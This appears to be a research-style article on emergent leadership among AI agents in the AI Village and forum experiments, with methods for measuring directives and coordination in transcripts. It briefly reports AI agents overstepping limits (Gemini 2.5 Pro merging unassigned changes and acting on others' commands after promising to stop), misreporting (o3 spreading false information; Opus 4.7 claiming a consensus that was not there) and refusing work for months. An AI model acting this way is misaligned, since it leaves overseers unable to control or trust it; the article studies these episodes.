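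Other agents did much of this work. Claude Opus 4.5 took each repair through testing and wrote six missing scenes from scratch, and Gemini 3 Pro built the testing tools. On Tuesday a banner still displayed the instruction to elect a leader, and GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term was a week, not a day. On Thursday DeepSeek declared the game "DEPLOYED AND SIGNED-OFF", about half an hour before the deadline.

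On Friday the agents held another election anyway. DeepSeek won 9-0, with a vote from its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time DeepSeek chose a knowledge base about the Village's history, and the team merged 40 entries covering the previous two weeks. The finished archive was on DeepSeek's computer, but DeepSeek was the only agent that couldn't use a graphical interface, because its model can't process images. So it couldn't upload the file to Google Drive in the usual way, and the other agents couldn't reach its computer over the network. It tried converting the archive to text and posting it in the chat in 12 pieces, but the first piece was too long and got cut off, and the archive was still on DeepSeek's computer when the week ended.

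DeepSeek was elected, so its leadership wasn't emergent. The episode is also weak evidence that agents willingly follow a leader they have chosen, because the organisers had said that the winner would choose the goal. An agent that refused to work on the game would have been disobeying the organisers as well as DeepSeek. The two unanimous or near-unanimous votes show that DeepSeek was acceptable to the other agents, but not how much it directed the work between the votes.

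### The leader that the agents trained

In late May 2026 the organisers gave the agents in #best the goal "Finetune your leader!" Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on examples of the behaviour you want. The agents used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 started the project, and Claude Opus 4.8 joined two days later.

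*AIs finetune their own leader* (AI Village, 2026), the organisers' account of the project, reports that the agents wanted little from a leader. GPT-5.5 defined the leader as a manager that would hand out the team's tasks rather than come up with its own ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed using a very small model and wrote ten example scenarios while the others were still getting started. The agents then added 25 examples of good leadership from the Village's history, for a total of 35, though training sets for even simple behaviours usually have hundreds or thousands of examples.

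The small models couldn't do the job. One version gave a sensible reply, then began posting the code for its actions as chat messages. AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader* reports that this version sent the organisers the same plea for help eight times in three minutes. The organisers then told the agents to train the most capable model available to them, another copy of Kimi K2.6.

The agents then wrote a prompt describing their ideal leader, gave it to the Kimi already on the team, and used its replies as training examples, which gave them 22 distinct rows. According to AI Village, that is far too few to teach a model a new ability, though it may be enough to teach it a style of giving orders. The organisers also wonder whether the training worked any better than putting the same 22 rows in the leader's prompt would have. Claude Opus 4.8 discovered that the team had been testing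 its candidates with a prompt that left out the current goal. AI Digest reports that adding one line with the goal raised a candidate's score from 0.793 to 0.927.

A trial version went live at the end of that week. It opened the Village's public website, which was showing its screen live, and got stuck watching itself. After closing the page, it chose to build a toolkit to help agents coordinate and gave each teammate a named task. The team finished the toolkit in one session.

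The permanent version, called Fine-Tuned Leader, started on June 1, when the organisers changed the goal to "Follow your leader!" Within minutes it announced Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, and assigned parts of it to agents by name. According to AI Digest, Kimi K2.6 built the command-line program, Claude Opus 4.8 the analysis and GPT-5.5 the web pages. The leader had a first version running the same day.

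It then assigned work in rounds, usually three to six a day, each with named owners and criteria for when a task was done. Nearly every round included some version of the order "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." By Friday the team had merged 60 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and had 392 automated tests. The dashboard worked, and its figures looked roughly right, although it counted Binksmith as one of the AI models.

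AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* reports that the leader made 111 requests of other agents, who agreed to all of them and carried out 99%. Other agents made 12 requests of the leader, and it carried out a third. The site ranks agents by a net figure, which here seems to be the requests an agent made minus those it received, divided by its hours in the Village. The leader's figure was (111 − 12) / 27 ≈ 3.7 per hour, and no other agent in the room was above 0.8.

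The 99% is less impressive when compared with agents that weren't leading anyone. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, other agents carried out 86% of Gemini's 155 requests. For GPT-5.6 Terra, which declined to do nearly anything for months, the figure was 82% of 55. Agents in the Village usually do what another agent asks, even if that agent isn't a leader, so Fine-Tuned Leader stands out mainly for how often it asked.

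The leader's teammates were also much better at carrying out assignments than at obeying its general rules. It ordered them not to pause, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so repeatedly, and the Village's software sent it automatic reminders to get back to work. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke the rule against searching nearly every day, when it finished a task and then searched the chat history for a new one from the leader. The 99% figure would presumably be lower if it included every breach of these standing orders.

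The agents could have voted the leader out at any time, but none of them called a vote. AI Village suggests that the leader's constant orders left them no time to think about how well it was leading, and that their habit of seeking consensus also kept them from replacing it. Their comments on its leadership were enthusiastic to the end. When the organisers asked separate copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 what makes a good leader, both argued against micromanagement, so the models can at least describe a different style. But the week's goal was to follow the leader, so an agent that takes its goals from the organisers had a good reason to keep following, whatever it thought of the leader's orders.

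On Friday the leader ran out of credits, the prepaid budget for running its model, and was inactive from about 11:33 a.m. to 12:32 p.m. In that hour its four teammates reviewed one another's work, ran more tests and merged eight pull requests, numbers 51 to 58. Over the whole week they averaged about three an hour. After the leader returned, it issued four more rounds of testing assignments, and the pull request count rose from 58 to 60 by the end of the day.

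This is the closest thing in the Village to an experiment that removes the leader, and the work didn't depend on a steady supply of orders. The team had also kept working on Wednesday, when a technical fix took the leader offline. But pull requests vary in size, and useful testing may produce few of them. The agents also already had four days of the leader's plans, and the project was almost finished. An hour without a leader on the first morning would have been a harder test, because someone would have had to decide what to build.

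Fine-Tuned Leader, which left the Village on June 8, was a very clear case of a designated leader. The organisers asked for a leader, put "Leader" in its name and told the others to follow it. It gave orders, as its teammates had trained it to do.

### Since July 2026

The Village's newer goals haven't produced a clearer case of an emergent leader. According to AI Digest, the agents in #best competed to be the best assistant in the week of June 29. The rules assigned a different agent to play a human boss each day. Gemini 3.5 Flash was Dr. Evelyn Carter, GPT-5.5 ran a food charity as Maya Chen, and Claude Opus 4.8 was an independent game developer called Theo.

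For most of the next four months, at least some agents had individual assignments. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote serial fiction, and GPT-5.6 Terra was supposed to maximise views on its YouTube channel. An agent with its own assignment has little reason to direct others, although Gemini came to rely on Claude Opus 4.8 to publish its chapters, retitle them and catch its continuity errors.

The agents returned to shared work on November 11, when they began a census of the world's AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's job was to publish changes, but only with explicit permission. It merged changes that nobody had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of its twelve items. GPT-6 Astra ordered it to stop several times. Each time Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction", and then it acted on a publishing command meant for another agent. Gemini had given similar orders thirteen months earlier, when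 it told other agents that their goals were countermanded.

GPT-6 Astra may have had some formal authority here, since Gemini's memory file mentions "project leadership" that ordered another agent to review its work. Either way, a few sharp orders don't make GPT-6 Astra the leader of the Village. In the December table on GPT-5.6 Terra's profile, GPT-6 Astra's net figure is 0.0 requests per hour, and none of the 38 agents is above 0.3. These are averages over many hours, so an agent could have led one project for a week without standing out, but no agent constantly directs the rest. The current goal, "Maximize your own joy", runs until December 11 and leaves the agents even less to organise.

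### Which of these leaders emerged?

None of the well-known episodes meets every condition for emergent leadership, but two less dramatic ones come closer.

| Agent | Did someone give it the role? | Did others act on its directions? | Did it last? | Emergent leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, live event, 2025 | It was responsible for the venue | They mostly relied on its false information | For weeks, until the organisers intervened | No |
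| Gemini 2.5 Pro, poverty goal, October 2025 | No | Yes, in the switch to email | About a day | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, January 2026 | Yes, by election | Yes, on its choice of goals | A week | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | No | Yes, on the plan for training a leader | About two days | Briefly, perhaps |
| Fine-Tuned Leader, June 2026 | Yes, by the organisers and its teammates | Yes, on nearly every assignment | A week | No |
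| DeepSeek-V3.2, in #rest, 2026 | No | Probably | Apparently for months | Possibly |

Nobody had put Claude Opus 4.7 in charge of the project to train a leader, but its plan determined what the others did. It focused the group on what the leader should be good at, what personality it should have and what data to train it on. When Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a larger model, Opus 4.7 did not take up the suggestion. It assumed that GPT-5.5, which hadn't replied, agreed with its plan, and told Kimi that they were close to a consensus. Kimi agreed, and the team spent two days training small models. The organisers then rejected the plan, and AI Village describes Kimi as leading from that point.

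Opus 4.7's net figure in #best was 0.8 requests per hour, second only to Fine-Tuned Leader. When the newer Opus 4.8 replaced it there, Opus 4.7 moved to #rest, where its figure was 0.0. It was the same model and had kept its memory, but #rest was full of agents working on their own projects. Its leadership in May seems to have depended on having a joint task and three teammates who were slower to propose a plan.

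DeepSeek-V3.2 is the longer-running candidate. It had the highest net figure among the agents in #rest, at 1.0 requests per hour. The runner-up had 0.3. Its week in office in January can hardly explain this, because the average covers so many hours. In May, when every agent in #rest could choose its own goal, DeepSeek was coordinating a project across the Village. It had no working terminal, and other agents carried out all the practical steps.

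But Binksmith notes that DeepSeek sometimes has to ask other agents to do things that require a graphical interface. A request to click a button probably counts toward its total just as an instruction about what to work on next does. If most of its requests were for help like this, DeepSeek was the agent that needed the most help. Someone could check by sorting its requests in the published transcripts into favours and assignments, then seeing whether the agents that received assignments changed what they were doing.

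## Measuring leadership in a transcript

Measuring leadership from requests like DeepSeek-V3.2's takes a log, some rules for reading it and a little arithmetic. Most disagreements come from the rules. Two careful people can name different leaders from the same log if one counts polite suggestions as orders and the other doesn't, or if one counts all the orders and the other counts only those that worked.

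### From the log to a set of counts

The first step is to split the log into messages, each with a sender, a time and a text. Group chat software already does this. In a code repository or a folder of documents, researchers have to decide whether a review comment, an edited to-do list or a note in another agent's file also counts as a message, since any of these can contain instructions for an agent.

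The next step is to mark each directive and its addressees. Orders to a whole team need a counting rule, because telling four teammates to stop testing a setting could count as one directive or four. Ji and colleagues published two formulas for counting proposals in their simulated village. The first counts how many other agents an agent makes plans for, and the second counts the plans. An agent that writes ten plans for the same neighbour scores 1 on the first and 10 on the second.

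In the groundwater run where agent_2 took over the planning, Wang and colleagues counted only instructions to named teammates. Of these 56 instructions, agent_2 wrote 31, or 55%. The count presumably leaves out the posts in which agent_2 announced that some lines of search were closed "for everyone", although they were among its broadest orders.

Researchers then have to match each directive to what the addressee did next, and a record of actions is much better for this than the addressee's own report. Wang and colleagues combined the forum's reading record with the log of submissions to trace one of agent_2's orders from start to finish. Agent_3 opened the post about two minutes after agent_2 wrote it, announced within another minute that it was taking the step, and submitted the assigned settings two and a half minutes later.

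Matching orders to later actions requires a time limit, because almost any order will eventually resemble something an agent does. The right limit depends on the agents. When a post in these forums referred to an earlier one, the median gap was 13 minutes for agents running on Qwen3.8-27B and 48 minutes for those on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A half-hour limit would catch more than half of the Qwen agents' replies but less than half of the DeepSeek agents', so the DeepSeek agents would look less obedient only because they were slower.

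If the log also records reading, it is worth calculating uptake twice, once for all directives and once for those the addressee saw.

### The formulas

For an agent *i*, let Mᵢ be the number of messages it wrote, Dᵢ the number of directives it issued, and Fᵢ the number of those directives that their addressees carried out. ΣM, ΣD and ΣF are the totals for the team, and wⱼᵢ is the number of times agent *j* named agent *i*.

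| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Message share | Mᵢ / ΣM | How much of the talking the agent does |
| Directive share | Dᵢ / ΣD | How much of the ordering it does |
| Directives per message | Dᵢ / Mᵢ | How bossy it is when it talks |
| Uptake | Fᵢ / Dᵢ | How often the others do what it tells them |
| Share of followed directives | Fᵢ / ΣF | How much of the obeying goes to this agent |
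| Times named | Σⱼ wⱼᵢ | How often the others mention it |

Uptake alone can mislead, because an agent that gives one easy order that is followed has an uptake of 100%. An agent's share of the team's followed directives is harder to inflate this way. It equals the agent's share of all directives times its uptake, divided by the uptake of the whole team. But an agent can still raise it by issuing many orders, even if the others ignore most of them.

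Counting how often other agents name an agent is easy and requires no judgement about what a directive is. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* did this for its simulated elections, adding 1 to an agent's score whenever another agent mentioned it or nominated it to speak next. Candidates whose profile favoured the group averaged 82.6, and those whose profile favoured beating the others averaged 63.4. The difference was not statistically significant, although the second type often received no votes. So agents can mention another agent often without wanting it in charge, and some of the mentions may be complaints. In the groundwater run, 302 posts by other agents named agent_2, but 248 named agent_4, which had made the early discovery.

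All of these measures describe single agents. To describe how unevenly a team divides its directives, researchers borrow from economics. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* applies the index to companies by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Squaring gives large shares more weight. Four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index also works with shares between 0 and 1, so that the four firms score 0.26 and a monopoly scores 1 (ProMarket, 2024). On this scale, the lowest possible score is 1/n, when all n agents have equal shares.

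The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, starts from the agents' counts sorted from smallest to largest:

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when all counts are equal and (n − 1)/n when one of n agents has everything. *Evaluating Cooperation* gives this formula too, but its reported "Gini Index" for harvest sharing is higher in the more equal groups (0.97 against 0.79), so those figures are presumably 1 − G. Checking whether a higher value means more or less equality in a given paper helps avoid calling an equal team unequal.

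The two indices can also move in opposite directions as groups grow. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) measured how unequally agents contributed to reasoning in groups of 8 to 512. From the smallest groups to the largest, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and the effective number of agents, usually calculated as 1/H, fell from 88% of the group to 64%. But 64% of 512 is about 328 agents, which gives an H of only 0.003, against about 0.14 in the group of eight. Judged by H alone, the larger group would look far less concentrated, only because it had more members. Comparing teams of different sizes requires rescaling H, for example to (H − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), which runs from 0 to 1 for a team of any size n.

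### A run with two possible leaders

In this invented run, four agents write 100 messages, and no message contains more than one directive.

| Agent | Messages | Directives | Followed | Directive share | Directives per message | Uptake | Share of followed directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 12 | 3 | 60% | 0.24 | 25% | 33% |
| B | 20 | 6 | 5 | 30% | 0.30 | 83% | 56% |
| C | 20 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 50% | 11% |
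| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | undefined | 0% |

A writes half of the messages and issues 12 of the 20 directives, so it leads by directive share, with 60%. B leads by followed directives, having issued five of the nine that other agents carried out. Since a leader needs followers, B is the better candidate for an emergent leader, though someone skimming the chat would probably name A.

The Herfindahl index for directives is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.46. An even split among four agents would give 0.25, so directives are fairly concentrated, about as much as if 1/0.46 ≈ 2.2 agents issued equal shares. The Gini coefficient is (−3×0 − 1×2 + 1×6 + 3×12) / (4×20) = 40/80 = 0.5, where the maximum for four agents is 0.75. For followed directives, the Herfindahl index is 0.43 and the Gini coefficient is 0.47. Both are nearly the same as before, even though the top agent has changed from A to B, because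 concentration indices measure how steep the hierarchy is and don't identify who is at the top.

These counts are so small that two matching errors could erase B's lead. If the person matching directives to actions credited B with one success too many and missed one of A's, A and B would really have four followed directives each. The gap in uptake is a little more reliable. If all 18 directives from A and B had been equally likely to succeed, and eight of them did, B would get five or more of the eight only about 3% of the time. But this calculation treats the directives as independent, which they rarely are, because an agent that agrees to the first step of a plan will usually take the second.

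The totals also cover the whole run. B might have given all five of its successful orders within fifteen minutes, so judging whether its leadership lasted would require the same counts for each part of the run.

### Who labels the messages?

Wang and colleagues had 166,831 posts from 707 runs, too many to read, so they searched for words that usually express a behaviour, read a sample of the matches and narrowed the search until most of the matches were right. The word "claim", for example, could mean that an agent was reserving an experiment or that it thought a teammate's claim was wrong. They describe their counts as approximate. Leadership is hard to search for because followers use the same words as leaders. A search for "assignments" would match posts by agents giving orders, but it would also match agent_1's post accepting one, which said it was taking a step "per a2's assignments".

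The other option is to give a language model each message and a definition, and have it decide whether the message fits. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, did this for 13,786 messages from 208 runs. In the basic version, seven different models discussed a fictional project, such as a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. El Kandoussi also included an eighth model, which its host had shut down and which posted only error notices, to see how the others reacted. The prompt gave each agent its nickname and a list of the other agents, but didn't assign it a role.

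One of the six labels, LEAD, was for a message that "assigns a task to a named agent" other than the sender. Two models from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, separately labelled every message, and a label counted only if both applied it. The labelling cost about $200, or less than a cent per message for each model.

Whether such labels are any good depends first on whether the judges agree, and raw agreement is a poor guide. Suppose that one judge marks 20 of the 100 messages in the invented run as directives and a lazy second judge marks none. They agree on 80% of the messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

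κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the lazy judge, pₑ is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0.

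If both judges mark 20 messages and have 16 of them in common, each marks four that the other doesn't, and both leave 76 unmarked. Then pₒ = 0.92. The two-by-two formula in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives pₑ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ = 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. The same rate of agreement also gives a lower kappa when directives are rarer. If each judge marked only two messages and they had one in common, they would agree on 98 of the 100, but kappa would be only 0.49.

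El Kandoussi reports that the two models agreed with each other at a mean kappa of 0.785 over the six labels, and at 0.712 for LEAD. Agreement with a human is often more useful to know. Gemini and a person who labelled a random sample of 609 messages agreed at a mean kappa of 0.73, and at 0.80 for LEAD. The LEAD result is good evidence that a model can recognise an assignment about as a person would, though only one person labelled the sample.

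The human check also caught an error that kappa could not reveal because both models had made it. They had labelled messages that tagged every agent in the group, including the broken one, as attempts to make up for that agent's absence.

Kappa also doesn't show whose messages the judges disagree about. If the first judge's 20 directives in the κ = 0.75 example are those in the table, counting only the 16 that both judges marked would remove four. If all four were A's, its directive share would fall from 60% to 8/16, or 50%. If all four were B's, A's share would rise to 12/16, or 75%. Anyone using two judges to identify a leader should look at their disagreements agent by agent, or calculate the shares twice, once with the messages both judges marked and once with those either judge marked. El Kandoussi reran the statistics with messages that either judge had marked, and the main conclusions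 held.

Small changes in labelling can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used language models to relabel the data for 37 social-science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. Labelling errors led to the wrong statistical conclusion in 31 to 50% of cases, even with models that were highly capable at the time, and a different model or prompt could reverse the conclusion. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but a researcher who tries several prompts can still keep the one whose labels show a leader. El Kandoussi guarded against this by finalising the definitions after about 35 pilot runs and excluding those runs from the results.

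El Kandoussi found that some models reliably assigned tasks more often than others, but this doesn't show that each group had a leader. LEAD labels disappeared when each agent worked alone, but that is nearly true by definition, since a lone agent has no teammate to name. The study also couldn't measure whether agents acted on the tasks they were assigned, because they could only talk. One agent told another to "finalize the Stripe integration by Thursday", but the app was fictional.

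### Looking for coordination without reading the messages

Some researchers skip the labelling and look for statistical traces of coordination in what the agents do. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used groups of ten agents that never exchanged a message. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others had guessed or how many others there were.

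Riedl (2026), a plain-language summary of the same work, gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, which is too high. Agents that all reason alike will go back and forth between the two forever. The group can win if, say, five agents settle on 5 and the other five on 6, so the agents have to become different from one another without talking about it.

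Riedl's method starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

The mutual information between a fair coin toss X and Y is 1 bit if Y is a copy of X and 0 if Y is a separate toss. In time-delayed mutual information, X describes something about the group now and Y describes something about it later, here one round later. A high value means that X helps to predict Y.

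That predictive information can come from different places, and Riedl divides it up for each pair of agents:

I(both agents now; both agents next round) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

U₁ is the information that only the first agent's guess provides, and U₂ is the information that only the second's provides. R is redundancy, the information that either guess provides on its own. S is synergy, the information available only from both guesses together. For example, you need to see both of two coin tosses to learn anything about whether they match. Riedl calculates S for every pair and takes the median as the group's score. A second test measures how well the group's total error predicts its own next value, then subtracts the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts that value. A positive difference suggests that the group as a whole carries information that the individual agents don't.

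The difficulty is that agents can look coordinated when they are only reacting to the same news. All ten learn at the same moment that the total was too high, and all ten guess lower. Their numbers then move together, although no agent is taking account of any other. Riedl uses several controls to separate this from real coordination:

- A row shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. The round's total stays the same, but the record no longer shows who guessed what. If the score drops, it depended on particular agents keeping particular roles.
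- A column shuffle disturbs the timing of the guesses, which breaks up the way agents adjust to one another from round to round.
- Detrending subtracts each agent's steady drift up or down before the analysis, so that ten agents drifting in the same direction no longer count as a team.
- A functional null model replaces the agents with simple programs that search for the number without any coordination, and subtracts what those would have done.

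The choice of control can reverse the result. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, and personas with added advice to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might play. In one version of the pairwise analysis, which sorted the guesses into three levels, the detrended data showed clear synergy in the plain groups (p = 0.0004) and none in the groups with the added advice (p = 0.991). When the comparison was with the uncoordinated programs, the plain groups showed no synergy (p = 0.999) and only the groups with the advice passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second control stricter, which seems right for this task, since a straight line is a poor description of how a guessing strategy changes. A researcher who used only the first control would have concluded that the plain groups were coordinating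 and the groups with the advice were not.

The method also works much better for describing hundreds of groups than for judging a single one. In the test based on the group's total error, about 3.5% of individual runs had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% or so expected by chance. The evidence became strong only when Riedl pooled the runs.

Even a clear result wouldn't identify a leader. The synergy between agents 3 and 7 is a single number that doesn't indicate which one influences the other, and taking the median over all 45 pairs removes any information about individual agents. A high average across the pairs that include agent 3 would only show that its guesses fit together with those of other agents. A follower that adjusts to everyone might score as high as a leader that everyone adjusts to. Strong leadership could even lower the score, because if nine agents copied the tenth,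 their guesses would provide mostly redundant information.

A leader requires a measure with a direction. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, propose semantic transfer entropy, which measures how much one speaker's words help to predict another's. A language model estimates the probability of what X says next, once with the whole conversation available and once with Y's earlier messages hidden from that prediction:

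STE(Y→X) = average of [ log p(X | X's past, Y's past, others' past) − log p(X | X's past, others' past) ]

In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the measure averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. So it did identify the person leading the conversation. But it measures influence on words, and a high score doesn't always indicate leadership. Someone who asks questions makes the answers more predictable without giving orders, and an agent that repeats its instructions back but ignores them could give its supposed leader a high score. The measure seems most useful for deciding which pairs of agents to read about in a huge log.

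### Common errors

The most frequent mistake is probably counting suggestions as orders, and grammar doesn't reliably distinguish them. In El Kandoussi's chats, the question "can you please update the dev environment?" assigns a task to a particular agent, while the statement that "we should also consider" a simpler interface assigns nothing to anyone. A workable rule is to count a message as a directive only if a reader could tell who is supposed to do what. If six of A's 12 directives in the invented run were only suggestions that nobody took up, excluding them would leave A and B with six each and double A's uptake to 50%, making A look less dominant and more effective.

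Requests for help, such as DeepSeek's requests to click a button, need their own label.

It is harder to avoid crediting a directive for something the addressee would have done anyway. The log shows only what happened after the directive, so the best check is to run the addressee again without it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran a similar test on ideas. The researchers traced a point in one agent's output back to the earlier messages that seemed to support it, then replayed the same agent with the same role and task. The point appeared 95.8% of the time with the original messages, 96.0% with a reworded version that kept the support (a control for the effect of changing the wording), and 2.1% without the support.

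An order such as "test these coordinates next" contains both an instruction and information. Deleting the whole message from the replay would make the action disappear even if the addressee cared only about the coordinates. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how far agents shift when researchers alter what they hear from others, and concluded that its measure captured a response to evidence in general, not a specifically social one. A fairer test of leadership would keep the coordinates in the replay and delete only the instruction to test them.

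The correction can change which agent ranks first. Suppose replays of the invented run show that the addressees would have done three of B's five followed tasks without being asked, and none of A's three. B's orders then made a difference in two cases and A's in three, so A ranks first again. B's uptake may have been high because it often told agents to do what they were already about to do.

Finally, if the agents have private channels, a transcript of the public chat may not reveal the leader at all. In the invented run, D issued no directives and wrote only ten messages. If D had also privately told A what to say before each of A's orders, D would be running the team, yet every figure in the table would still be correct. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) at least separates public talk from private monologue, counting the words each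 agent says publicly and recording what share of its actions are monologue. A private message to a teammate belongs in the counts of both messages and directives, unlike a monologue, which addresses nobody and should be left out of both. Before calculating anything, it helps to list every route by which one agent's text could have reached another, including direct messages, shared files, code comments and notes that people passed along, and to check that the log covers them all.

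## Counting how often one agent takes charge

With a rule for marking directives, researchers can count leaders across many runs instead of describing a single case. The most useful count comes from Wang and colleagues, who mainly studied whether a fixed budget of agents does best as separate individuals, one large team or many small teams. In an appendix, they searched the agents' messages to one another for leaders and found very few.

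### The forum experiment

The count covers 707 runs on eleven of the twelve tasks. Wang and colleagues left out the twelfth, which was about attacking a web browser. Teams had two to 32 agents, all running on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Each agent kept its own record of scores over the twelve hours, and the team's score was that of its best valid submission.

The agents could choose whether to use the forum, and the software attached the posting agent's best score so far to every post. The agents learned about the forum from a single note in the first prompt, which described them as "independently attacking this exact task", and nobody reminded them later.

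This setup does better than most on the check for a planted leader. Every member of a team received the same instructions and tools. The note recommended some habits, such as scanning the titles before each new experiment, but none that would favour one agent over another. The members' numbers, from agent_0 upwards, were almost the only difference between them at the start. The wording also encouraged independence more than leadership. The count excludes the orchestrated teams because they had no forum.

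### Five runs out of 707

Wang and colleagues counted instructions addressed to a named teammate. Agents gave eight or more of these instructions in 149 of the 707 runs. One agent gave most of the instructions over the whole run in only five of those 149, all with small teams working on the groundwater task. Typically, the most directive agent gave about a third of them.

| Runs counted | Runs with one dominant agent | Rate |
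|---|---|---|
| All forum runs | 5 of 707 | 0.7% |
| Runs with at least eight instructions to named teammates | 5 of 149 | 3.4% |
| Runs on the groundwater task | 5 of about 100 | about 5% |
| Runs on the other ten tasks | 0 of about 600 | 0% |

The 0.7% figure is more useful to someone about to start a team like these on a similar mix of tasks. The 3.4% figure is for someone who already knows that the agents in a team are giving each other orders and wonders whether most of the orders come from one agent. Quoting only the 3.4% would make leaders seem almost five times as common, because it leaves out the 558 teams that gave few orders or none.

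Both rates are imprecise. If these runs were a random sample of similar runs, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.2% to 1.6% for the first rate and 1.1% to 7.7% for the second.

The count could also miss leaders. It would leave out an agent that gave seven instructions, even if its teammates obeyed all of them, and an agent that led through posts to the whole team without naming anybody. The word search used for the count probably missed some instructions too.

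However, the count doesn't show whether the other agents obeyed. Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full and checked it against the logs. For the other four, they report only that one agent dominated the instructions, so the experiment has one well-documented emergent leader and four possible ones.

Team size also matters, because in a team of two, one agent gives more than half of the instructions unless they tie, while in a team of 32, it would have to give more than its 31 teammates combined. This may be part of the reason all five cases were small teams. The fact that there were only five suggests that pairs rarely gave each other eight instructions, or that the researchers wanted more than a bare majority.

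### Why the groundwater task?

About one run in seven was on the groundwater task. If a dominant agent were equally likely on every task, the chance of all five cases falling on this one would be (1/7)⁵, or about 1 in 17,000. Something about the task seems to make a dominant agent more likely.

An answer is nine numbers giving the position, size, concentration, start time and duration of the contamination source. A program called the judge scores each answer. Each agent may submit only once every 120 seconds, or at most 360 times in twelve hours, and Wang and colleagues describe these submission slots as the scarce resource. When two agents try the same nine numbers, they waste a slot. Avoiding this requires knowing what every other agent is about to try, which is a natural job for a coordinator.

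But scarcity can't be the whole explanation. Three other tasks had the same two-minute limit, and a geophysics task allowed only one submission every 36 minutes, yet none of them produced a dominant agent. All five tasks come from *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a benchmark designed around two kinds of feedback: quick tests that agents can run themselves, and slower, authoritative scores from the judge. How much an agent can learn from its own tests varies by task. In a task about placing advertisements, agents could use a local scorer as often as they liked, and in one about formal proofs, they could check a proof on their own machines.

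The groundwater agents had noisy readings from monitoring wells, but the rules barred the standard simulation software, and the score depended mostly on predictions for wells and dates they couldn't see. They therefore had more reason to search by submitting answers, and each submission used up a slot.

The groundwater work is also unusually easy to assign. Nine numbers fit in one line of a post, a teammate can submit them within minutes, and the score immediately shows whether the idea was good. Assigning part of a long proof takes more explanation, and the result may take hours. A groundwater agent that gives up its turn loses little, since it can resubmit a teammate's best answer and have it count on its own record. Resubmitting in this way became a habit in 61% of the groundwater teams.

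Most of these teams managed without a leader. In 86% of them, agents reserved experiments by announcing what they were about to try. In two runs, Wang and colleagues could match each reservation to a submission. In 43% of these reservations, the agent picked numbers that nobody had tried and submitted them within two minutes. But in a third, a teammate had already tried the same numbers minutes earlier. A coordinator could have prevented some of this duplication.

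Some independent evidence suggests that scarcity encourages this model to centralise. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents a problem whose facts were split among the members. Each agent could read only one message, but it could transfer this allowance to another agent. Without being told to, the agents pooled their allowances so that one member could read everything, and these hubs raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. When the researchers capped how much one agent could collect, the groups passed the facts along in relays instead. However, a hub like this doesn't have to give orders, and the option to transfer allowances made pooling a fairly obvious solution.

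Other teams have needed a coordinator but not produced one. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) split an eight-step invoice calculation among eight agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one step each. All ten runs failed on the same question: whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end. The agents discussed it in every run but never agreed. In the groundwater run that Wang and colleagues read in full, an agent dealt with a similar disagreement in seven minutes.

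### Five hours under agent_2

That run had five agents and 494 posts. In it, agent_4 made a breakthrough at 1.42 hours with a score of 56.7, and agent_2 took over the planning eight minutes later. In its first plan, agent_2 took part of the search for itself and corrected the values that agent_1 was planning to use. agent_4 had better results than agent_2, but agents in these forums didn't agree more readily with whichever teammate had the best score.

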